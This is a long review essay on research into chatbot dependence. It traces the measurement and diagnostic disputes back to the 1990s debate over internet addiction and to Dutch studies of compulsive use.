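Many chatbot researchers have added them together anyway. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and traced where the studies' questions came from. Researchers had adapted scales for addiction to computers, smartphones and social media, and one study included seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. One AI addiction scale drew on a questionnaire derived from Charlton's early work on attitudes to computers.

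Researchers sometimes adapt existing scales to AI with very few changes. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, took items from several scales, added the word "chatbot" after "AI", removed overlapping questions and standardised the answer options. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, which covered AI dependence at work, used eight items from a smartphone addiction scale. One of them, about trying and failing to spend less time on AI, is almost the same as Young's question about cutting back.

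Rewording a question written for one activity does not make it valid for another. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of these scales "presuppose rather than test" that problematic AI use resembles gambling, gaming or social media addiction. A researcher who asks only about the symptoms of gambling can find only those symptoms. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, another review, warns that adapted scales may miss problems more specific to AI, such as trusting fluent answers too much or treating the program as a person.

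Young defined "Internet" as all online activity, even though her own results showed large differences between chat rooms and the Web. Many current scales also ask about "AI" as a whole, so a student who does all his homework with ChatGPT and a widow who talks to a companion chatbot every night can get the same score. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) at least separates escapist role-play, companionship and endless pursuit of information.

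*The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* shows how much an adapted scale can differ from its source. The researchers rewrote Young's later 20-item Internet Addiction Test for generative AI. Their version had 15 items, including one about AI as an "external brain". They meant it to measure functional reliance instead of addiction, and it probably does that better than Young's questions would. But its scores are of little use for judging whether someone can stop talking to a companion chatbot.

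Other scales mix different things in a single score. Dagnino and colleagues describe one whose items include finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A person could agree with any one of these and reject the other two.

In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 Chinese students who considered themselves highly dependent on conversational AI. They drew up 51 questionnaire items from the interviews and older scales, then used factor analysis to reduce them to 20. The items fell into four groups, which they called uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact.

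In a survey of 892 students, negative impact and withdrawal were weakly associated with lower well-being, while uncontrollability and mood modification had no clear relationship with it. Depression showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.54 for negative impact and 0.25 for uncontrollability. The result is close to Charlton and Danforth's distinction because "uncontrollability", though it sounds much worse, here mostly combines being absorbed in AI with needing more of it, which they had classed as largely peripheral.

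These correlations are partly circular, because students who say that AI has harmed their relationships are likely to report difficulties with friends on another questionnaire, whatever the cause. Even so, the total score is a poor guide to harm. Suppose a student agrees completely with all ten items on uncontrollability and mood, scoring 6 on each, and disagrees with the ten on withdrawal and negative impact, scoring 2. Her average would be 4.0, compared with 3.83 among the 687 students in Chen and colleagues' validation sample. Like the happy newcomer of thirty years earlier, she would appear more dependent than a typical student while reporting almost no harm.

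Some researchers apply the components of addiction to Reddit posts instead of using a questionnaire. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which analyses 248,830 posts, renames several components to suit chatbots. Tolerance becomes "attachment to chatbot", although someone can become attached to a chatbot without spending more time on it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) treats frustration with updates to Character.AI as withdrawal. Some of those teenagers may have been badly distressed, but people also complain when a company removes a feature they like. Conflict was the most common component in the teenagers' posts, and only five posts described needing more use to stay satisfied. Since the researchers selected posts about overreliance, these counts have the same limitation as Young's.

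The choice of participants matters just as much with a questionnaire. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot. The trial's measure of problematic use includes an item about deceiving family, friends or therapists that closely follows Young's question about lying. After a week with ChatGPT, participants averaged 1.20 on this measure, where the minimum is 1. Young's volunteers would surely have scored much higher. Even with an average this low, a few participants could also have had serious problems.

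Small samples add another difficulty. In *Dual Drivers of Emotional and Efficiency Needs*, Liu adapted items from an internet addiction scale and surveyed 64 people. Liu reports that 14.29% of users over 46 had become deeply dependent, but that age group had 14 people, so the figure represents two of them.

Published rates still vary with the scale and the sample. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and another in which 33% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates had addictive patterns of use. The studies used different measures, so these rates can't establish whether the Zimbabwean students were worse off. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* avoids part of this problem by using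 an eight-item scale with no clinical cut-off, which can be used to compare how dependent students are without classifying any of them as ill.

A few researchers have started from human relationships instead of gambling. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapted questions about craving a romantic partner by replacing the partner with AI. This may suit companion chatbots better than questions about hours online, because users are often attached to a particular character. The original scale, however, was about a person who could leave, grow jealous or need looking after. Five experts judged the new wording clear and relevant, but this does not show that a high score means the same thing when the partner is a program.

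Researchers can also measure heavy involvement without calling it a symptom. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, used a seven-item Chatbot Intensity Scale that includes daily time, how many chatbots a person can confide in, and whether chatting is part of everyday life. One item covers whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots, nearly the reverse of Young's question about lying. The researchers measured well-being separately, at two points in time, with questions about life satisfaction, loneliness and social support. This let them examine whether the most involved users later became worse off, which would be impossible if a high score already counted as harm.

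## The dispute over whether it was a disorder

In March 1995 Ivan Goldberg, a psychiatrist in New York, invented "Internet Addiction Disorder" as a joke. According to Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997), the joke was for other psychiatrists who spent time online. He wrote it in the style of DSM-IV, the edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual then in use.

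Goldberg's announcement, transcribed in *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg* (1995), required significant impairment or distress and at least three of seven signs within a year for a diagnosis. The signs included needing more time online, failing to cut down and giving up important activities. Buying books about the internet counted towards one of them. Withdrawal could include dreams about the internet or, in the version Belluck quoted, "voluntary or involuntary typing movements of the fingers".

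Goldberg had closely imitated the manual's criteria for dependence on drugs, so little apart from the typing fingers showed that he was joking. Anderson's serious survey of college students drew on the same criteria and also required three of seven symptoms.

Tyler Johnson, a 17-year-old in British Columbia whom Belluck described in 1996, was one of those who joined Goldberg's support group in earnest. He spent more than six hours a day online, playing MUDs after school and again after dinner until as late as three or four in the morning. He had left his school's champion drag racing team and chosen internet addiction as a debate topic in French class. The joke had also reached doctors by June 1996, when the Canadian Medical Association Journal ran an article on the "new disorder". In it, Young said the disorder caused the same type of social problems as established addictions.

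Goldberg himself kept objecting to calling it a disorder. He told the New Yorker in 1997: "To medicalize every behavior by putting it into psychiatric nomenclature is ridiculous" (later reprinted in The Psychologist). He told the Daily Bruin (1998) that the internet was "about as addictive as work", since workaholics were simply working to avoid other problems in their lives.

### A separate disorder or a sign of another

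Goldberg's remark about work contains a serious argument against a separate diagnosis for internet overuse. If people overuse the internet to avoid other troubles, a doctor should treat those troubles, and a separate diagnosis could distract from them.

Shapira and colleagues (2000) examined this in *Psychiatric features of individuals with problematic internet use*, using standard face-to-face psychiatric interviews. The 20 people they interviewed could not control their internet use, and it distressed them, took up a great deal of time or caused social, work or money problems. All 20 met the criteria for an impulse control disorder, the group that then included pathological gambling, but all had also had at least one other psychiatric disorder during their lives. Of 14 patients the same team had studied earlier, 11 had bipolar disorder, which involves periods of abnormally high mood and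 energy. Someone in such a period may sleep very little and pursue almost anything intensely, so nights spent in a chat room could easily be a symptom of bipolar disorder.

Shaffer, Hall and Vander Bilt (2000), in *Computer addiction*, argued that researchers had yet to show that computer addiction was a valid condition. They thought excessive use might, in most cases, be a symptom of a more basic disorder. Shaffer made the same argument in *Psychiatric Times*, adding that every patient who sought treatment at McLean Hospital's computer addiction clinic had at least one other disorder. He allowed that some cases might be a disorder in their own right.

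These figures are less decisive than they look. People with several problems are more likely to see a psychiatrist, so patients will show more overlap than heavy users in general. Shapira's team also excluded anyone who overused the internet only during periods of high mood, so those periods can't fully explain the overuse of any of the 20 who had bipolar disorder. Overlap is also common in undisputed conditions. Many problem drinkers, for example, are depressed. In *Problematic internet use* (2003), Shapira and colleagues still left open whether these patients had a distinct disorder.

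In a 2008 editorial in the American Journal of Psychiatry, Jerald Block, a psychiatrist in Oregon, argued that internet addiction was a common and distinct disorder that belonged in the next edition of the diagnostic manual. He defined it by excessive use, withdrawal, tolerance and harm. Much of his evidence came from South Korea, where ten people had died of heart and lung problems in internet cafés and the government had begun training counsellors. Block accepted that about 86% of cases involved another diagnosis, but he argued that American patients came in for the other condition and that therapists who didn't ask about computer use missed the overuse.

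Block was probably right that doctors were missing cases. But his most alarming evidence was mainly about games, so it does little to show whether people needed treatment for talking too much on IRC.

The overlap can't settle the matter because both sides expect to find it. A woman might start spending her nights in a chat room because she is depressed. If she stops when the depression lifts, the chat was a symptom, but if she still can't stop, she has a second problem that needs its own treatment. Psychiatrists could tell these cases apart only by following patients over time, which Shapira's interviews were not designed to do.

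### Addicted to what?

Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, was willing to call excessive internet use an addiction if it had the six components he saw in other addictions. The activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour (salience) and changes their mood (mood modification). They need more of it to get the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad when they can't do it (withdrawal). It interferes with the rest of their life (conflict), and they return to it after trying to stop (relapse).

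This is a demanding standard. MUDs dominated Tyler Johnson's days, and his leaving the racing team may have indicated conflict. But Belluck's article gives no sign that he needed longer and longer sessions, felt bad without them or had tried to stop. On that evidence he was not addicted, although his MUD use probably left him very tired at school.

Griffiths published case studies of five heavy computer users in 2000 and judged only two of them addicted. The others mostly used the computer to make up for things such as a lack of friends or a disability. He also distinguished being addicted to the internet from pursuing another addiction on it. A compulsive gambler who uses betting sites, for example, is addicted to gambling rather than to the internet. Chat rooms and online role-playing games were harder to classify, but Griffiths thought they came closest to an addiction to the internet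 itself, because their users were doing something they would not have done anywhere else.

John Grohol, a psychologist who ran the website Mental Health Net, objected that people who spent long hours online were mostly talking to one another, and that socialising is not a disorder. Few people would say that a teenager who talks to her friends on the phone all evening is addicted to the telephone.

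Grohol's objection fits the early stories well. Curtis's student was enjoying other people's company, though he missed his train because of it. The objection is a good reason not to treat hours of conversation as evidence of illness, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can lose control of conversation, since people also lose control of eating, which is just as natural.

The objection is weaker still for companion chatbots because it depends on there being a person at the other end. Someone who spends all evening in a chat room is at least keeping up with friends. Somebody would first have to show that an evening with a chatbot has the same value as socialising. Griffiths's distinction applies more easily to chatbots. A person who uses one to write sexual stories may have a problem with pornography, while a person who can't stop asking it about his symptoms may have a problem with health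 anxiety. Calling both "AI addicts" would hide what each needs help with.

### Friends as an addiction

By the 2010s researchers had proposed addictions to a long list of everyday activities. In *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (2015), Joël Billieux and colleagues argued that many of these proposals came from the same faulty method. Researchers noticed that some people did something a great deal and assumed it was an addiction. They then adapted the criteria for drug addiction to the activity and checked whether these people had traits already found in drug users.

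Kardefelt-Winther (2015), in a commentary on the article, argued that this kind of research was biased towards finding the similarities it assumed. He recommended starting instead with the problems people have with each activity. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* describes a further objection, that tolerance and withdrawal may make sense for drugs but not for behaviour. The critics who raised it also recommended asking people with first-hand experience to describe the problem.

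Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, showed how easily the method could produce an absurd disorder. They took questions from four social media scales and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends". The 807 participants, recruited mainly through British universities, rated how far they agreed with 37 statements, including one that they became irritable if they couldn't see their friends.

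The questionnaire passed several of the usual tests. People's scores were fairly stable over four weeks, and those with higher scores reported seeing their friends more and taking more risks. Satchell and colleagues then applied a common scoring rule for social media addiction, which counts anyone who scores at least 3 out of 5 on more than half of the items as addicted. The rule classified 69% of the sample as addicted to their friends.

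The scoring rule explains much of this result. A score of 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so people could be classed as addicts without agreeing with any item. The stricter version, which required at least 3 on every item, identified only five people (0.62%), but someone who answered "neither agree nor disagree" to all 37 items would still have counted as an addict.

Satchell and colleagues meant the study as satire, and its absurd rate of addiction came mainly from counting affection as a symptom. Participants averaged 3.34 on the questions about thinking of their friends and wanting to see them, but only 2.37 on those about neglecting sleep, work or family. A researcher who required clear evidence of harm, as Charlton and Danforth's distinction between engagement and addiction suggests, would have classified far fewer participants as addicted.

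The study gives a strong reason not to count heavy chatbot users as addicts just because they look forward to talking. It does not rule out that some people have serious problems with chatbots, just as some may damage a marriage by spending every night with friends. A psychiatrist who had helped prepare DSM-IV made a similar argument in Psychiatric Times. He said its editors had left out caffeine addiction because dependence on coffee causes most people little trouble, and he thought most internet users deserved the same "benign neglect". He treated the small minority who did have trouble as a separate question.

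Some critics would define behavioural addiction more strictly. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* describes a definition that requires serious impairment or distress and persistence over time. The definition excludes any behaviour that another disorder explains, that the person has wilfully chosen, or that is a way of coping, even a harmful one. The exclusion for coping seems too broad, because many people with alcohol problems drink to cope and may still be addicted. Applied to chatbots, it could rule out addiction in most people who turned to one because they were lonely, however harmful their use became.

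### What the manuals include

The American Psychiatric Association published the next edition of its manual, DSM-5, in 2013. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* explains that the manual's editors moved gambling from the impulse control disorders to the chapter on addictions. The editors thus accepted that people could be addicted to an activity without taking a drug, but they did not make internet addiction a diagnosis.

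Instead, they listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, with nine proposed symptoms, of which a person must have five within a year. The symptoms include preoccupation, deceiving others and playing to escape, all of which also appear in Young's questions. Mennig, Tennie and Barke (2020), in *A psychometric approach to assessments of problematic use of online pornography*, point out that social networking was not included even as a condition for further study. General internet use and chat were also left out.

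The World Health Organization made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11, its international classification of diseases, which took effect in 2022. People with the disorder lose control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue despite negative consequences, typically for at least a year. The core features do not include tolerance or withdrawal, which removes one of the critics' main complaints.

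ICD-11 has no diagnosis for general internet use or for chat, but it has a residual category for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". *Does nose spray addiction exist?* describes three conditions that Brand and colleagues proposed for placing a behaviour in this category. There must be evidence that the behaviour causes real impairment in daily life, theories of addiction must explain the behaviour well, and it must involve the same psychological mechanisms as other addictions.

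Under these decisions, a student who failed his courses while killing monsters on an adventure MUD might now qualify for a diagnosis of gaming disorder, but probably not if he had spent the time talking on LambdaMOO or IRC. Companion chatbots are similarly hard to classify, since a long role-play with a fictional character is partly a game and partly a conversation.

The lack of a diagnosis does not mean that nobody is harmed. Committees leave conditions out when evidence is limited or when they can't agree on a definition, and the evidence is still limited. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, published in August 2026, notes that research on behavioural addictions lacks rigorous studies that follow impairment over time.

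In a custody case that Belluck reported, a woman in the Pacific Northwest was online so much that she neglected to order heating oil, feed her children properly or get them medical care. Her former husband sued for custody, and the psychologist Jonathan Kandell had to write to the judge, who didn't believe in internet addiction. The children needed food and heat whether or not the judge was right about the diagnosis. But a diagnosis can bring practical help, and Young wanted official recognition partly so that insurers would pay for therapy.

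### The same dispute over chatbots

Billieux has since disputed the idea of chatbot addiction. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for drug use disorders. They argued that researchers should not call heavy use an addiction without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that existing studies lacked it. They warned that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

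Others were more alarmed. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) compared chatbot companies to a drug pusher giving out free samples in a schoolyard. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argued more carefully that ChatGPT could foster dependence because it remembers users, adapts to them, answers every question seriously and requires little in return. Human company takes effort and can disappoint, so people might come to prefer something that offers many of the same rewards more easily.

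This is a plausible account of how dependence could develop, but it is not evidence that dependence has developed. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, and Yankouskaya and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without applying formal diagnostic criteria. They also discuss people who rely on ChatGPT for company together with people who rely on it to finish their work, which could be separate problems by Griffiths's reasoning.

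*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, analyzes 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers selected these from posts and comments published in 14 communities between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, then coded the reasons, symptoms and attempts to recover. "AI Genie" refers to users getting exactly what they want with minimal effort.

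The researchers assigned 125 entries to escapist role-play, 86 to companionship and 13 to endless questioning, leaving 110 unclassified. People in the role-play group were absorbed in stories and often wrote about particular fictional characters or celebrities. Those in the companionship group were attached to the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, and loneliness was a common theme.

Efforts to cut back also seemed to work differently in the two groups. Among those who rated making real connections, it helped all four people in the companionship group and none of the three in the role-play group. Seven people are far too few to establish a difference, but this pattern is what one would expect if the role-players mainly missed having a story. It also supports the old suspicion that "internet addiction" combined several problems under one name.

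Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. The researchers calculated their percentages from only those 197, so the figures would be much lower as percentages of all 334.

| Griffiths's component | Entries | Share of the 197 with symptoms | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% | 33% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32% | 19% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% | 13% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% | 11% |
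| Mood modification | 28 | 14% | 8% |
| Tolerance | Not found in the usual sense | – | – |

The researchers present these accounts as a response to the "AIholic" critique, and the accounts partly answer it on impairment. Some people wrote that chatbots were cutting deeply into their schoolwork or that they had neglected more important things. The critics had said this kind of harm was missing, but it appears in only 63 entries, and nobody checked these reports against grades, work records or a clinical interview. Thinking about chatbots a great deal was much more common, and an enthusiast might do that too.

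The evidence for loss of control is better. One person repeatedly deleted the app and downloaded it again, much as some of Young's Dependents threw out their modems and bought new ones. Another kept deleting a ChatGPT account but couldn't stop. Enthusiasm is a poor explanation for this, because these people were acting against their own decisions. Not everyone lost control, however. Simply cutting down or quitting was rated helpful in 13 of the 28 entries that included a rating for it, but not in the other 15.

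The study also has some of the circularity that Kardefelt-Winther criticised. The researchers used Griffiths's components to guide their coding of symptoms, then treated the match with those components as support for calling the problem an addiction. To their credit, they reported that they had not found tolerance in the sense of people needing ever more time to get the same effect. But they then suggested that tolerance might instead mean using chatbots for a wider range of things. A component is weak evidence of addiction if researchers can redefine it whenever they fail to find it.

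The posts also cannot show whether chatbot overuse is a separate disorder. In 22 role-play entries, people described maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One had struggled with this for a long time before trying Character.AI, and wrote that the app made it far more intense. Shaffer could reasonably call that case a symptom of an older problem, while Block could reply that the app had made it worse and that a therapist should ask about the app. Without interviews like Shapira's, nobody knows how many of the others had a disorder before they started using chatbots.

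The new evidence answers the old objections least well on sampling. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence", then discarded entries from people who did not say they had the problem. This was a sensible way to learn what such people go through, and it follows the critics' advice to ask those with first-hand experience. But it can't show how common the problem is, for the same reason that Young's 80% couldn't. Each entry is also a single post or comment, so one person could account for several.

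## Why live conversation was hard to leave

Curtis thought LambdaMOO's heaviest players were addicted to communication, and Young's Dependents favored chat rooms and MUDs over the Web. One explanation is that live conversation gave people a quick reward and had no obvious stopping point. Someone who went online in 1996 to look up a train time was finished when she found it. In a chat room, she got a reply within a minute, wanted to answer it, and might see a friend arrive as she was about to leave.

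### A quick answer at any hour

Meerkerk's Rotterdam doctoral thesis, *Pwned by the Internet* (2007), draws on three accounts of what makes an online activity addictive. Orford pointed to easy availability, an intense emotional reward that comes quickly, and the chance to carry on without a break. Cooper, writing about online pornography, listed access, affordability and anonymity. Young and her colleagues listed anonymity, convenience and escape. Meerkerk's research group thought that people became addicted to particular activities and not to the internet itself, so they used the term "compulsive internet use" to mean loss of control, preoccupation and withdrawal-like distress.

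Chat rooms fit all three lists, but television fits them nearly as well, because it is cheap, private and always on, and it helps people escape. Unlike a chat room, though, television has nobody who answers. *Compulsive Internet Use Among Adolescents* (van den Eijnden, Spijkerman and colleagues, 2009) suggests that the quick reward for adolescents may be the feeling of being connected and accepted. E-mail can provide that feeling too, but more slowly. A student who sends an e-mail at midnight has little reason to stay up for the reply, while a student in a chat room has a reason to wait another minute. If the quick reply matters, live chat should cause more trouble than e-mail.

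The reward was also unpredictable, since a channel could be dull all evening and then suddenly become very funny. Meerkerk describes Putnam's theory that online pornography is hard to give up partly because people find something exciting only after an unpredictable number of attempts, as with a slot machine. Putnam's theory was about sexual arousal, but the same could be true of someone who keeps checking whether a favorite friend has logged on.

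Typing made the sessions longer. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, notes that a typed conversation takes several times as long as a spoken one with the same content. He suggests that people may not notice this, and that if four hours of chat feel like one, they may conclude that they like the other person very much. This is a hypothesis, but even if it is wrong, slow typing explains some of the long hours in the old figures. Four hours on a MUD may have contained only about an hour's worth of ordinary talk.

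### Why people confided in strangers

Some people also found it easier to say personal things online. The social psychologists McKenna and Bargh argued in 2000 that the internet differed from ordinary life in four ways. People could be more anonymous, and they had more control over the time and pace of a conversation. Physical appearance and distance also mattered much less as "gating features", which stop a relationship before it starts.

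Their account of how this leads to closeness starts with anonymity. A woman whose friends know her as cheerful can tell a stranger in a chat room that she is often miserable, because his disapproval would do her little harm. If he accepts what she says, she feels that somebody knows her as she really is. Bargh, McKenna and Fitzsimons (2002), in *Can You See the Real Me?*, compared this to confiding in a stranger on a train. Train passengers usually never meet again, but the woman can find the same stranger in the chat room tomorrow, and a friendship can develop quickly.

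Bargh and his colleagues tested part of this account with students at New York University. In the first experiment, 46 students listed traits they showed to others (the "actual self") and traits they had but could not usually express (the "true self"). They then talked in pairs for 5 or 15 minutes, either in a chat room or face to face. Afterwards, the students pressed a key to indicate whether each word shown on a screen described them. A faster response suggested that the trait was more readily in mind.

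Students responded faster to their true-self words after chatting online than after meeting in person, and faster to their actual-self words after meeting in person. The length of the conversation made no difference. The effect did not appear in a second experiment, in which 36 students only expected to have a conversation, so it seems to have come from the conversation itself. A third experiment randomly assigned 40 students to meet online or in person, and those who met online conveyed their true selves to their partners better.

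These samples were small, but the results make it plausible that typed chat leads people to reveal things they normally keep to themselves. They don't show that people find it hard to stop chatting. The first experiment couldn't test whether people would stay too long, because the experimenter ended every conversation.

Walther had proposed a broader explanation, the hyperpersonal model, in *Computer-Mediated Communication* (1996). According to the model, people who meet online can come to like each other more than they would have in person. Suppose a woman in a chat room learns that the man she is talking to plays the cello. She can't see or hear him, so she imagines from this clue that he is gentle and cultured. He chooses what to tell her and can reword a sentence before sending it. She then writes to him as if he were the man she has imagined, and he begins to behave a little more like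 that man. This makes her like him more, which encourages him to keep behaving that way.

Researchers have found evidence for several of these steps. In an experiment that Walther describes, people who wrote about themselves on a blog as if they were outgoing later rated themselves as more outgoing. In another experiment, encouraging feedback strengthened the effect. But researchers have seldom tested the model's whole cycle.

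Walther's model also doesn't fully explain live chat. He first thought delayed messages were best for friendly talk, because people could write when they were free and felt no pressure to stick to the task. Other researchers soon observed that people in live games and chat systems became sociable very quickly. Players of one sword-fighting game produced more social and emotional talk than talk about the game, even during duels. Walther accepts that live systems offer many of the same benefits. His model can therefore explain why people became fond of their online friends, but not why a chat room would be harder to leave than an e-mail inbox, since e-mail, if anything, gives people more time to polish what they write.

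The evidence is mixed on whether people reveal more online. Walther reports from his own research that strangers who type devote a larger share of their conversation to personal questions and disclosures than strangers who talk in person. But Ruppel and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a 2017 meta-analysis and found more disclosure face to face overall. The size of the difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure and whether they used surveys or experiments. Slow typing may explain part of the disagreement, since a conversation with far fewer words can be more personal and still contain fewer disclosures. Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) assigned 81 mixed-sex pairs to text chat, text chat with video, or a meeting in person, and found that text had only indirect effects on how much the partners liked each other. Anonymity probably helped some people to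 confide, particularly those with something to hide from their friends, but typing did not generally make people open up.

### The Dutch school study

The best early test of whether live conversation leads to loss of control is a 2008 study by Regina van den Eijnden, Meerkerk and colleagues, included in Meerkerk's thesis. It followed 663 pupils aged 12 to 15 at four schools in the southern Netherlands. They filled in questionnaires in class in November 2003 and again in June 2004, an interval the researchers give as six months. Only 6% of the original group dropped out.

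The pupils reported how often they did eight online activities, including e-mail, instant messaging, visiting chat rooms, gaming, downloading and looking for information. They also answered ten questions about compulsive use, such as how often they stayed online despite meaning to stop and how often they lost sleep because of the internet.

Instant messaging and chat room use in November both predicted compulsive use in June. The researchers concluded that only live communication, and not e-mail, had this relationship, as one would expect if quick replies matter. Anonymity is a less likely explanation, because instant messenger users had to add each other's addresses before they could talk, so pupils were mostly talking to people they knew.

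However, the model behind these results did not control for how compulsive the pupils' use already was in November. Pupils who were already struggling might simply have chatted more. For instant messaging, the researchers ran a second model that included earlier compulsive use, depression and loneliness. They left chat rooms out of it because chat room use had shown no relationship with depression or loneliness. As a result, the evidence is weaker for chat rooms, the activity closest to IRC and MUDs. Only 5% of pupils visited a chat room daily in November and 3% in June, compared with about half who used instant messaging every day.

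In the second model, instant messaging still predicted later compulsive use, with a standardized coefficient of 0.09. If two pupils were alike in November except that one messaged one standard deviation more, she would be expected to score 0.09 standard deviations higher on compulsive use in June, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Earlier compulsive use was a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.75. Messaging also predicted later depression (0.10), while lonelier pupils later messaged slightly less (−0.12).

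Compulsive use and depression did not predict later messaging, which makes it somewhat more likely that the messaging came first. But the correlation between messaging and compulsive use was already 0.64 in November. So most of the relationship had developed before the study began, and the study can't show how.

Measuring the pupils twice also can't rule out a shared cause. A boy who finds it hard to stop doing anything he enjoys might message a great deal in November and lose control of his internet use by June. Adjusting for his November score removes only the effect his temperament had had by then. If his temperament makes his use more compulsive after that, messaging will still appear to be the cause. The researchers acknowledged that two measurements give only an indication of cause and that a consistent pattern over three or more would be more convincing. They also had no evidence on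 whether the effects lasted beyond six months.

Another difficulty is that the scale included questions about how often pupils looked forward to their next session and thought about the internet while offline, which Charlton and Danforth would have called signs of engagement. A girl who enjoyed messaging her friends could score higher on these questions without having lost control of her internet use.

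### Erotica and online games

Two other Dutch studies found that different activities were more closely related to compulsive use. In one, Meerkerk and his colleagues surveyed 447 adults who spent at least 16 hours a week online for private purposes, and 229 of them answered again a year later. Looking for erotica predicted an increase in compulsive use (coefficient 0.132), but chatting (0.017), gaming, surfing and searching for information did not.

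Van den Eijnden also worked on *Compulsive Internet Use* (van Rooij, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2010), which used annual surveys of nearly 5,000 Dutch adolescents. Chatting and instant messaging were both associated with compulsive use, but online gaming had the strongest association. Among the 1,421 adolescents who took part in both 2007 and 2008, changes in gaming were also most closely related to changes in compulsive use.

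| Study | People followed | Leading activity | Result for live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School study (2008) | 663 pupils aged 12 to 15, for six months | Instant messaging and chat rooms | Instant messaging: 0.09 after allowing for earlier compulsive use |
| Adult study (Meerkerk) | 229 heavy users, for a year | Erotica: 0.132 | Chatting: 0.017, not significant |
| Gaming study (van Rooij and colleagues) | 1,421 adolescents, for a year | Online gaming | Associated with compulsive use, but less strongly than gaming |

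The adult result is weaker than it appears. The researchers tested 11 activities, so there was roughly a 40% chance that at least one would be significant even if none had any effect. Erotica was also related to compulsive use within each survey, so luck is a less likely explanation. But only about nine of the 447 people said they spent more than ten hours a week on erotica, compared with about 87 for chatting. Meerkerk suspected that some had underreported their use out of embarrassment.

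Chatting was also more strongly related to compulsive use than the 0.017 suggests. Before any adjustments, people who chatted more at the start had higher compulsive use scores a year later, and this correlation (0.226) was the largest for any activity. It almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how compulsive people's use already was. These people had all had internet access at home for at least a year, so any problems chatting caused might have begun before the first survey.

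The categories also overlap. Meerkerk points out that someone conducting an erotic relationship by chat might have counted the time as erotica, and many online games involve a lot of conversation. The adolescent survey listed Habbo Hotel separately from chatting, although it was a virtual world where users mainly chatted. Some of the apparent differences between conversation and other activities may therefore come from how the activities were labelled.

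Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different problems on one scale. In a later study, van Rooij, Ferguson and van de Mheen measured problematic social media use and problematic gaming separately, and found that instant messaging was associated with the first and gaming with the second. A general scale combines these problems, so which activity has the strongest association depends partly on who is in the sample. If a survey includes many devoted gamers, that activity is likely to be gaming.

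These studies support the claim that live conversation was riskier than looking things up, but not that it was riskier than everything else online.

### Conversation, role-play and sex in one program

A companion chatbot combines activities that these surveys counted separately. In one conversation, a user might complain about her day, begin a story in which the character is a ship's captain, and end with a sex scene. The Dutch studies disagree about whether conversation, games or erotica carries the most risk, but that is little reassurance because a chatbot may offer some version of each. The risks don't necessarily add together, since hours spent on a story could replace hours the user would otherwise have spent on a game.

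The erotica finding may apply to companion chatbots more easily than the others, because pornography never required a partner who answered. The gaming finding is harder to apply, since most companion chatbots have no ranks or points, though some users are clearly absorbed in the stories. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* cites a study in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater well-being, which resembles the old contrast between chat and the Web. But greater well-being doesn't show that these people had more control over their use, and people who were already doing well may have been more likely to use chatbots for information.

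Some users do not choose to mix romance or sex into their role-play. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labeled as relevant to teenagers. Some described role-play that turned romantic or sexual when the user did not want it to. This is a problem in itself, but it is weak evidence of compulsion, since people are unlikely to keep returning for something they dislike. A better test would compare otherwise similar users with and without access to sexual role-play to see which group found it harder to cut down.

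### What chatbots keep

Quick replies are the feature of live chat that applies most directly to chatbots, which answer faster and more reliably than people in chat rooms did. The school study gives some reason to expect this to make chatbots harder to leave, but that is an inference from their design and could be partly wrong. If unpredictability kept people in chat rooms, a chatbot might be easier to leave because it answers reliably, although the quality of its answers still varies. Researchers could test the effect of speed by delaying replies for a randomly chosen half of a group of users and seeing whether they found it easier to stop.

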